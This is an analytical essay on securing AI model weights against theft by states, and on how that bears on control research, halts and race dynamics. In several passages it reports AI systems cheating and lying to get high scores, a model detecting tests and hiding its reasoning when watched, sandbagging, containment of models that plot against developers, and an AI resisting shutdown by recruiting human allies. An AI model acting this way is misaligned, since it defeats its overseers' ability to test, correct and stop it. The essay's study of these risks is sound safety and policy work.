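Some leaders will tighten security only after a theft. A comment in the exchange, apparently by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical case. A company builds a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold, mainly for commercial reasons and undeterred by the risk of theft. China steals the model immediately. The American government then secures the laboratory, so later models are safe from theft. But China's research is now much faster too, and to stay ahead the government races towards systems far smarter than people.

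In this scenario the laboratory ends up with excellent security, but too late to protect the model that mattered. Greenblatt argues that the useful question is when a laboratory will have extreme security, not whether it will have any. If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations, which he thinks would probably have meant a longer delay before wildly superhuman systems.

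He considers the objection that an unprepared company might have to stop work while it installs the security, which would itself provide more time. He doubts that this would happen in practice, especially if powerful systems arrive soon. The pause might also come too early, since he would prefer to pause once the company has AI that can transform research.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, gives a similar sequence with dates. In this forecast, American companies reach roughly SL3 during 2026. China steals the best American model in early 2027, the government finds out within a month, and the company tightens its defences. Going from SL3 to SL5 for weights then takes about 12 months, even with a top-priority government effort and AI systems that are superhuman at cybersecurity. Security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops mostly expected a state to steal a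 leading American model before 2030. Such workshops probably attract people who already worry about theft, so the poll is better evidence of opinion in the field than of the odds of theft.

The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. In December 2026, the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If a crash programme started that month and took as long as Dean expects, it would finish around the end of 2027.

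A laboratory that has already lost one model has almost as much reason to guard the next as it had to guard the first. In Levin's central case, Y reaches superintelligence in month 58 if it steals nothing and in month 40 if it steals X's current model. If Y also steals the next model when X finishes it in month 4, Y has one 20-month step left and reaches superintelligence in month 24. If it steals the last model as well, it has superintelligence in month 8, at the same time as X. The first theft therefore shortens X's lead by 18 months, and each later theft shortens it by another 16.

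### The inputs against the evidence of 2026

Levin puts eight months between a model that automates most research and superintelligence, and experienced forecasters now take similar speeds seriously. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that progress at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

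The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revised its forecasts a few days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. With both, China could build on the model much as Levin assumes, without having to rediscover how its developer made it.

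These forecasts rest heavily on METR's report, and much of the evidence behind it is hidden. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic complained that the report leaves out too much. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

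Another reason for caution is that less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Their methods now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Arrival in 2027 is a serious possibility, so a three-year plan for weight security has a good chance of finishing too late.

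A speed-up of 1.7 times is far below the tenfold speed-up in Greenblatt's scenario. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the thief used the stolen model only as a research assistant, today's speed-up would cut the time needed to catch up by about 40%, and a tenfold speed-up would cut it by 90%. A theft in 2026 would be serious, but a theft from the same company a year or two later could take away more than twice as much time.

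The 18 months Levin gives Y to catch up looks long compared with past gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk adds two months to that average, making it nine, because American companies often hold back their best models.

The present gap may understate how long it would take to match a well-guarded model, though. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models through distillation and other means. A company that used its best model only internally would give them little to distil. Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 may be possible if the United States stops distillation and evasion of its chip export controls. That matches Levin's range,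 but Anthropic favours both measures and would benefit commercially from them.

The shorter gaps can change the result of the half-speed test. If Y needs nine months to catch up instead of Levin's pessimistic 12, X can count on 19 months without a leak, which is still enough for the 16 months of work at half speed. If Y needs only four, X can count on 14 months and can't run at half speed even with perfect security. Security can preserve only the lead that a developer has, and good open-weight models reduce that lead further.

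The one-fifth ratio of compute in Levin's example matches the AI Futures Project's estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. The group expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. More recent figures look worse for China, although they measure other things. The 16-fold advantage that ChinaTalk reports is between leading laboratories. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as the American company Nvidia. That ratio exaggerates China's shortage because China also uses foreign chips.

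Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate the computing capacity of one large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and sales records to work out which chips probably fill it. Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

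These ratios don't settle how much compute a thief would have, because a government could pool the compute its companies now use separately. In AI 2027, China puts its new chips into one site until it holds about 10% of the world's AI compute, as much as a top American laboratory. A thief with that much compute would be in the first row of the compute table and would need the same eight months as X. If the stolen model went to one Chinese company with a sixteenth of X's compute, X would have a lead of at least a year under either rule. So the estimated time lost to a theft depends heavily on whether the government behind it would pool its country's chips.

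### Whether a thief always stays behind

Levin's figures also bear on the objection to Stein-Perlman that a thief is always behind. A theft on the day training ends gives Y the full 18 months. If nobody notices the theft, a cap on outgoing traffic that makes the copying take 18 days reduces this by only about 3%.

The objection is right that a thief with less compute probably won't finish first if the leader goes as fast as it can. In Levin's central case, Y needs 40 months even with the stolen model, while X needs eight. But X keeps all of that lead only if it spends nothing on safety.

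In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner grants that the United States might still come out narrowly ahead after a theft, but argues that a lead of one or two months would leave no margin for safety, whereas one or two years would leave a reasonable one. He worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before AI research speeds up sharply, because even a thief who was far behind could then start its own rapid progress. He admits that stealing GPT-4, the leading model at the time, would not have helped China much without the methods for making it.

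He gives two reasons why a thief might overtake the leader. The first is that China could build data centres faster than the United States, though so far it has not. Cottier and Bye project that the Inner Mongolia site will remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. The second, which doesn't depend on who builds more, is that China might be less cautious. Under the proportional rule, a leader with five times the thief's compute loses its whole advantage if it devotes four-fifths of its compute to safety and the thief devotes none.

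## Judging what the time could be used for

The value of the months lost to a leak depends on what people would have done with them. Researchers might have found a way to control stronger systems, the developer might have run its own model more carefully, and governments might have agreed to stop. Even if none of that had happened, everyone would have lived a little longer. Someone who doubts that control will work can reject some of these uses and still accept others.

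### Research on control

If control is impossible in principle, extra time will not produce a method of control. Otherwise, extra time helps only if researchers can find a workable method in roughly the time available and tell it apart from methods that only look good, and if developers then adopt it.

A crude model shows how much the first two conditions matter. Let $q$ be the chance that a workable method exists. If it does, suppose researchers need $\tau$ years on average to find it and are equally likely to succeed in any month of searching. If they have $T$ years anyway, an extra $\Delta$ years raises the chance of success by

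$$q\left(e^{-T/\tau} - e^{-(T+\Delta)/\tau}\right)$$

The table gives the gain from one extra year when researchers already have one.

| Average search, if a method exists | Gain if $q$ is 50% | Gain if $q$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 points | 2.4 points |
| 5 years | 7 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 years | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 years | 1 point | 0.2 points |

Someone as pessimistic as MIRI belongs near the bottom right. The gain there is only 0.2 percentage points, but that share of eight billion lives is about 16 million. The model probably overstates the chance of success in the early years, though. If researchers have to complete many steps in order, a fifty-year project has almost no chance of being finished in its second year.

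Paul Christiano is better placed than most to judge how far along the work is. He helped invent the training on human feedback used for ChatGPT, led safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he speaks only for himself. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

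Paul Christiano's estimates for particular approaches are low. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which he gave no current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He puts the chance that his own research centre succeeds closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. The overall odds could still be decent. Three independent approaches with a 30% chance each, for example, would give a 66% chance that at least one works. But the approaches may well fail together, because they all have to work on systems smarter than their designers.

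Researchers are also finding it harder to tell whether a method has worked. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's model Astra could detect that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. More months of research help little if researchers can't distinguish a safe model from one that merely behaves well in tests.

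According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while AI research is speeding up. Most of the useful work would then happen in the last months before superintelligence, when the weights are also most worth stealing. Scher and colleagues doubt the plan because the first systems able to do such research may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. They say that even a five-year pause might not be long enough, although it could reduce the risk substantially.

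### Precautions by the developer

Braun's main example of safety work that a thief can ignore is "AI control", a research field that assumes a model may be working against its developer and tries to get useful work from it safely. "Containment" is a less ambiguous name.

A model that needs containing is probably capable of serious harm, which makes it worth stealing. Braun expects the best hacking agencies to spend heavily on getting it, and he doesn't think today's developers will be able to stop them in the coming years. He therefore thinks containment will be useful in the near future only if at least one of these holds:

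- Models that plot against their developers are too weak to be a top-priority target.
- Only developers who can withstand top-priority operations build such models, which rules out today's companies for at least several years.
- The work mainly advances the field, and pays off once developers have better security.
- A stolen copy does harm, but less than the stolen copy and the developer's own would do together.
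- The thieves contain the model well and don't misuse it.

Braun notes that the fourth exception is much weaker for models that could end humanity, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose an uncontained copy has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and containment cuts that to 5%. If nobody steals the model, containment lowers the risk by 25 percentage points. If a thief runs one uncontained copy, and the two copies fail independently, containing the developer's copy lowers the total risk by only 17.5 points, from 51% to 33.5%. If an uncontained copy instead has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, containment lowers the risk by 85 points without a theft but only 8.5 with one. People who are very pessimistic about uncontained AI therefore have the most reason to agree with Braun.

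Those who replied to him point out that preventing the model from escaping is only part of the purpose. Even if anyone could download the weights, the developer would still want its own copy to do honest work on safety and security, and would need to stop that copy from gaining power inside the company. One of them imagines that China steals a model and uses it heavily. China and the developer's country then agree to slow down and to keep the model from escaping on either side, though China doesn't have to contain it well in other respects. Meanwhile, the developer uses enormous amounts of AI labour to look for a cheaper and more robust form of alignment, or to build the case for stronger coordination.

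That is a good reason to continue containment after a theft, but it also shows how much the developer has lost. It could take precautions on its own before the theft, but now it needs a deal with each thief who has the model. According to the reply, too, the situation would be much worse, though not obviously fatal.

A thief may want some precautions anyway, since no government wants a model that sabotages its work. Braun came to think he had underestimated how much containment it takes to get useful work out of a hostile model. If so, thieves have more reason to contain the model, or less reason to steal it, though he places little hope in either. Another participant suggested publishing containment methods and advertising the reasons for them. This seems sensible, because it would help a careful thief, and developers can guard the weights without keeping the safety research secret. It won't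 help with a thief who is in too much of a hurry to use the methods. Someone also proposed building models that don't work without a supervising component, but a thief could steal whatever activates the model along with the weights.

Alignment doesn't remove the need for security either. If a rival steals a fully aligned model that needs no containment, its developer might soon face a war in which both sides use AI, or feel forced to build stronger models that are less likely to be aligned. Braun's argument therefore counts against alignment research as well as containment, if it counts against either, and it works better as an argument for protecting the weights.

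All this assumes that a developer with time to spare will spend it on precautions. Recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and used the pause to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez reports that the testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She blames competition, because every week of waiting lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. A thief who offered a stolen model to the public without safeguards might give OpenAI a reason to do so. But most of the pressure Rodriguez describes comes from companies that haven't stolen anything, so securing weights won't relieve it.

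### Halting before superintelligence

For people who judge control infeasible, the main policy is a halt, an enforced stop to development short of superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that only state force "that has the shape of law" can bring this about. That force must apply to everyone, and people must be able to predict and avoid it. Attacks on a single company or executive would achieve nothing, because the others would carry on.

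He rejects the claim that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. States slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without a world dictatorship, though some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a dictatorship could stop every country from getting them. For almost everybody, he writes, a ban would forbid just one more small thing: spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre to build a superintelligence.

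The nuclear precedent is encouraging about countries' ability to agree on limits, but less so about their ability to control weights. Unlike a few kilograms of plutonium, a stolen weights file can be copied a thousand times. A group that starts with a model just short of the forbidden level also may not need to spend billions of dollars to reach it.

Under a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.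 It would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. The halt could last for decades, until alignment research had a years-long record of success, among other conditions.

These limits apply mainly to training. The draft deliberately lets people keep using existing models, which is safe only if none of them is too dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to halt before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Otherwise governments would also have to control who runs which models, which would be more invasive. If such a model leaked before the halt, a ban on training would not prevent people from running the copies.

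Copies that are not yet dangerous also shorten a halt, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to improve them. According to the draft, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen threefold each year. The transformer design behind today's language models alone cut it by a factor of 7.2.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model before the halt took $10^{27}$ operations to train, and that another $10^{25}$ would make it dangerous. A group with the weights would need to do only the additional training, while a group without them would have to do the original training as well. The table shows how long it would take for each job to shrink to $10^{24}$ operations, the size at which the draft's rules change from a ban to monitoring.

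| Yearly fall in compute needed | Starting from stolen weights | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold, as in the past | 2 years | 6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6 years | 17 years |
| 1.2-fold | 13 years | 38 years |

If progress continues at its past rate, the theft shortens the useful life of the halt by about four years. If the restrictions on research work and progress slows to 1.2-fold a year, the loss is about 25 years. Stolen weights therefore do more damage to a halt that is otherwise effective. Governments could lower the limit as methods improve, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

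An early halt would leave fewer dangerous copies in existence. Someone who wants a halt now and thinks no existing model is near the threshold can reasonably treat weight security as secondary. Weight security matters much more if a halt is likely to come late.

### Having the security to stop later

Christiano shares much of this concern but not MIRI's pessimism. He told his Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He said the odds would be about even if developers built AI as fast as they could, but he hopes they will go slower and make the risk much lower. He presents these numbers as opinions, not as results calculated from a model, and they have changed quickly. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within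 three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November he thought the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later. In the interview with Patel, he said the laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure both their weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal the superintelligence while AI research was speeding up, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

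A leak or theft is most dangerous when a developer has a frightening model and decides to hold it back. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes Christiano as saying that if developers delayed deployment for safety reasons, there would be "a good chance those systems would leak or be stolen". The post adds that the developer would then suddenly be level with a rival even less able to proceed safely, and would lose most of its freedom to stop or to keep the model secret. thezvi thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up by ordinary means during a pause, but that theft could matter much more.

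This makes security a condition for stopping, whereas in Levin's example it only lengthened the lead. A company can wait for better evidence before it acts if its weights are safe. Otherwise, it has to keep going or accept that someone else may get the same model while it waits. MIRI would add that waiting for evidence is risky too, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities.

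Christiano also expects that governments would find it hard to shut down a powerful AI that was resisting them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that such a system could recruit human allies and exploit their disagreements. Ordinary people might not know whether they were watching an AI problem or a government abusing AI. Stolen copies would make this worse, because several governments might have to act at once, and each could suspect the others of using the emergency to get ahead.

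### Letting inspectors in without letting the weights out

States that agree to a halt will want proof that the others are obeying it. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to AI chips, and they admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Some of the inspectors would work for the states that the strictest security is meant to keep out.

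Better design can ease part of this conflict. An inspector needs to know how many chips a site has, how much computing they do, and whether they are training a new model or running an old one. None of that requires a copy of the weights. Training methods are harder to hide, because the draft has inspectors check that permitted runs use only approved methods. But approved methods would mostly be known ones, so a developer would lose less by showing them. The weights of a model near the threshold would still need full protection, even though foreign inspectors would regularly visit the building that holds them.

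Too much secrecy would also ruin a halt, because a laboratory that lets nobody in may protect its weights perfectly but gives its rivals no reason to believe it has stopped. Scher and colleagues expect each superpower to assume that the other is hiding chips. They want coalition members to locate existing chips rather than rely on countries to hand them over voluntarily, and they hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits.

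That technology isn't ready. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the consultancy Gladstone AI with his brother Edouard, says the United States can't yet confidently verify that China has stopped. He also calls a treaty a "non-starter" in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, because the US Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect a deal between the two presidents only after an AI incident with a real death toll. Their example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. A deal made that quickly would have to work with however many copies of the strongest models were already in circulation. If the Harrises are right, governments can't wait until negotiations begin to secure model weights.

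The diplomacy of autumn 2026 began from a narrower agreement, made in November 2024, in which the US and Chinese governments agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article published shortly before President Xi's expected visit to Washington in September, proposed building on this by adding loss of control and self-improving AI to talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners. Those talks already covered financial stability and misuse by malicious groups. The article presented a slowdown as a way to gain time for checks against covert development, independent tests of dangerous abilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. That agenda is much more modest than a ban, but enforcing a ban would require all three measures.

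Some American legislators want to go further. On 23 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar put forward the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is on the reading list for The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. But a national ban would not bind anyone who had stolen an American model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Stealing an American model could cut that time to almost nothing.

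The argument for a halt also has a gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and finds two claims that they argue much less fully than the danger itself: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. Someone can believe that superintelligence would kill everyone and still think a treaty has little chance.

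Even a small chance of a halt gives weight security considerable value. Suppose someone expects a 10% chance of a halt that would last if no weights leaked, and thinks leaks would end half of such halts. Perfect security would then raise the chance of a lasting halt from 5% to 10%, which doubles the chance of survival if they see no other way to survive.

### More years of life

Delay has some value even if nobody uses the extra time for anything. About eight billion people are alive, so putting off the end of the world by a year gives them roughly eight billion more years of life in total. This is the only one of the four uses that remains if control is impossible and no halt ever happens.

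A leak affects these years only if it changes when superintelligence arrives. In Levin's example, X reaches superintelligence in eight months at full speed, or in 16 if it gives half its compute to safety. If a leak makes X abandon the slower course, everyone loses eight months, which adds up to about 5.3 billion years of life. Cutting the chance of a leak from 60% to 20% would then save about 2.1 billion years on average. If X would have gone at full speed anyway, the leak loses none of these years, because X still finishes in month eight and the thief finishes later.

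Writing in 2026 about the timing of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the deaths that a delay would allow. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence turned out well and cured most diseases, many of the people who died during a one-year delay would have lived much longer had there been no delay.

The two considerations can go into one sum. Let $P$ be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and let $L$ be the number of extra years that a good outcome would give each person who would otherwise die during the delay. If the delay doesn't change $P$, a year of it gives more life than it costs when

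$$P \times 8\ \text{billion} > (1-P) \times 60\ \text{million} \times L$$

| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Extra years each person must gain for delay to be a net loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 15 |
| 50% | More than 133 |
| 90% | More than 1,200 |

Someone who is 90% sure of disaster should welcome delay unless a good outcome would extend lives by more than a thousand years. Bostrom's point is much stronger for an optimist. At a 10% risk, the threshold is about 15 years. A cure for most fatal diseases could easily add more than that, so a year's delay that achieved nothing else would be a loss.

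The calculation changes quickly if people use the delay to make superintelligence safer. Lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million of the people now alive, on average. At a 10% risk, a year's delay would lose at most 54 million lives that superintelligence might have saved, so even the optimist should accept the delay if it lowers the risk by just one point.

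## Checking whether better security speeds up the race

All these uses of time assume that securing weights gives people more time. But in his exchange with Levin, Habryka wrote that he didn't know whether hardening models against theft would make the race to superintelligence better or worse.

### Whether theft makes winning worth less

Peter Jordan argues in *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that securing the laboratories could speed up the race. If anyone could steal any trained model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only a rich philanthropist who wanted everyone to have such a system would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever finished first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world lies between these extremes, and Jordan infers that each step towards better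 security makes racing more attractive.

Another writer points out that security also changes the loser's incentives. A state that expects to steal the winner's model soon after losing the race has less reason to fear losing. Better security therefore gives governments two reasons to race, because it makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening. The writer presents this as one plausible effect and doesn't claim that security is harmful overall.

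Some academic work supports the argument. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed while racing towards a dangerous military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Good security probably makes a small lead more valuable in this way, because it helps the leader keep it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states have less to gain from racing than people often suppose, partly because they might lose their lead to theft. This implies that better security would make racing more attractive, but the paper lowers its estimate of the expected benefit only "modestly".

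If Jordan's reasoning were right, nobody should invest much at current levels of security, because several governments would immediately steal the result. He said he was confused, then, that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

The puzzle has grown since an older online discussion in which someone wondered whether fear of theft explained why nobody was paying for billion-dollar training runs. Developers now spend that much, even though their security is still at or just below SL3.

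The likely explanation is that a company keeps most of its income after a state steals its model. A spy agency with a copy of Claude doesn't get Anthropic's customers, and its government would have trouble selling the model openly. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and export restrictions over distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. He would be unlikely to treat stolen weights more leniently. Banerjee thinks states are also unlikely to publish a stolen model, since admitting to the theft would hurt them diplomatically. Someone in the older discussion noted that film studios and software companies still invest hundreds of millions of dollars in files that anyone can copy.

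A simple formula shows how much theft would have to take away before investors gave up. Let $V$ be what a model earns if nobody steals it, $p$ the chance of theft, and $k$ the share of earnings the developer keeps after a theft. Then

$$\text{expected earnings} = V\,(1 - p(1-k))$$

Investors who expect enormous earnings from a model will tolerate very poor security. Suppose a model costs $20 billion and would earn $100 billion, and the chance of theft is 60%. If the developer keeps three-quarters of its earnings after a theft, its expected earnings are $85 billion. If a theft wiped out all its earnings, the expected figure would still be $40 billion, twice the model's cost.

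So for companies, Jordan's argument applies mainly to thieves who would sell the model or give it away. Those are more often criminals and disgruntled insiders than foreign intelligence services. The added security in going from SL3 to SL5 is mostly meant to keep out states. Theft by states takes little revenue from a company, so preventing it should add little to the company's commercial incentive to race.

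A government has different reasons for racing. It may want a military advantage that depends on nobody else having the model. Theft by a rival state would destroy that advantage, so the moat argument (a moat is whatever stops competitors from taking a company's market) gets stronger if governments take over the race. Even then, the threat of theft may not discourage them much. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games it describes, yet it still found that companies and nations have strong incentives to compete.

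Tighter security also slows down the company that adopts it. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company that drastically tightens security on its own will do research and ship products more slowly. For example, if fewer employees can access the weights, some employees can't run experiments they otherwise would have.

### Rivals who can't see each other

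Habryka thought the secrecy mattered more than the larger prize. A government that fears its competitor has a decisive model, and can't steal the model to check, may race harder than one that knows the truth. He guessed that it would be best if the major nations could all access each other's models.

He compared this with counting nuclear warheads. Suppose two sides are equally matched, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be a disaster, each side builds more as insurance, sees the other doing the same, and builds more again. If each could count the other's warheads, both could settle for fewer, even if they planned cautiously.

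How bad this gets depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose fear makes both raise their spending by 10%, and each then adds a fraction $c$ of whatever the other adds. Spending eventually rises by

$$\frac{10\%}{1-c}$$

If each side adds half of what the other adds, spending rises by 20% in total. If each adds nine-tenths of what the other adds, spending doubles. If each fully matches the other, spending rises without limit.

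Levin answered that models differ from warheads in three relevant ways. A spy who steals a model to inspect it also gains the model, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any. A model that automates AI research helps build the next model, while having more warheads does little to help a country build them faster. Extra warheads are also nearly useless once a country has several thousand, regardless of how many its opponent has. A government that steals a frightening model and declines to build on it may therefore give its opponent a huge advantage.

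Levin also expected companies to underestimate how close their rivals were to superintelligence, just as they underestimate how close they are themselves, so he doubted that fear would be the usual mistake. Habryka replied that countries might underreact now and overreact later, as they did with COVID. He added that if compute matters more than weights, as he expected, models are more like warheads after all. But he agreed that letting more of the world's computers do AI research with the best model was "very scary" and an important argument against spreading it.

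Levin's objections seem decisive against theft as a form of inspection, but not against inspection itself. Theft also provides rather poor information, because the thief learns how good one model is but not whether the developer has a better one. A spy who had stolen Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 would still not have known about Model 2. The victim learns nothing about the thief, so theft informs only one of the two frightened governments.

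Better information doesn't always reduce competition either. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Theft tends to make them compete harder, because it reveals the gap and closes it at the same time. Using a related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, which stolen AI weights could let it do.

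Some evidence supports Habryka's side. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe development and faster, riskier development, and found that falling behind drove them towards the riskier choice. Security that keeps a rival far behind might therefore make the rival more reckless. But the participants were individuals playing a simplified game, and they bore the risks themselves, so the result applies only loosely to governments.

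### Access without a copy

If the problem is that rivals can't see each other's progress, they could in principle reveal it without handing over the weights. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when this would help. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, up to some maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the better AI model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay.

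A firm that secretly goes at full speed builds up a lead before its rival notices. If keeping pace with safety means going at half speed, and the rival takes six months to notice, the firm gains three months' worth of full-speed progress. The longer the rival takes to notice, the more tempting it is to cheat, and the harder it is for both firms to keep to the slower pace.

The delay matters only when the risk is in a middle range. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, both firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and the risk of disaster is constant once models get ahead of safety. These numbers are invented, but with them the model gives the following results:

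| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which both firms can hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race even with almost no delay |
| 5.5% | About 1 year |
| 7% | Almost 5 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Racing remains possible in every row, because a firm that expects its rival to race may as well race too. But if both firms believe the danger is severe, they can hold back even when each sees little of what the other is doing, whereas if they think it is slight, they will race however much they can see. In the model, the firms care only about profits and agree on the risk, so it is a poor guide to a contest between two governments that disagree about whether there is any danger.

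More visibility can even make things worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that can stop but never restart, and that don't fully trust each other to be rational. When each firm can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. With moderate trust, an arrangement in which both stop immediately can fail as detection gets faster, and become workable again only once detection is very fast.

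Someone in Habryka's exchange proposed that each side give the others limited access to its models through an interface while keeping the weights protected. Habryka agreed that this would bring much of the benefit if it could be verified, but said a rival can't easily tell whether the interface leads to the developer's most powerful model or whether the developer has deliberately weakened what the rival sees.

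Proving which model is answering is probably the easier part. The developer could publish a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that nobody can use to reconstruct the file. Once there are tamper-resistant chips that both sides trust, those chips could certify that they are running the file with that fingerprint.

Proving that the model is showing its full ability is harder. A developer can train a model to do badly on certain tasks, and models such as Astra can sometimes tell that someone is testing them. Inspectors would be more likely to detect hidden ability if they could retrain the model or examine its internal workings, but that would give them much closer access to the weights. They would also want to ask the model many questions, and with enough answers they could copy much of its ability by distillation. A strict limit on questions would protect the developer but leave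 the inspectors less certain.

Testing one model cannot show that the developer has no better model elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors have to account for the developer's compute, as they would under a treaty. Habryka suspected that it is hard to build confidence without leaking information. Another participant thought that a good enough system was possible with considerable effort, and that spies might provide one even if nobody set one up.

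Fudenberg and Koh suggest having independent evaluators such as METR work inside the developer, because they can report on models before release and so shorten the delay. Companies have begun to do this. It would be much harder between governments, because Beijing has no reason to rely on an American nonprofit when the developer hosting it can redact its findings, as Anthropic did with some of METR's.

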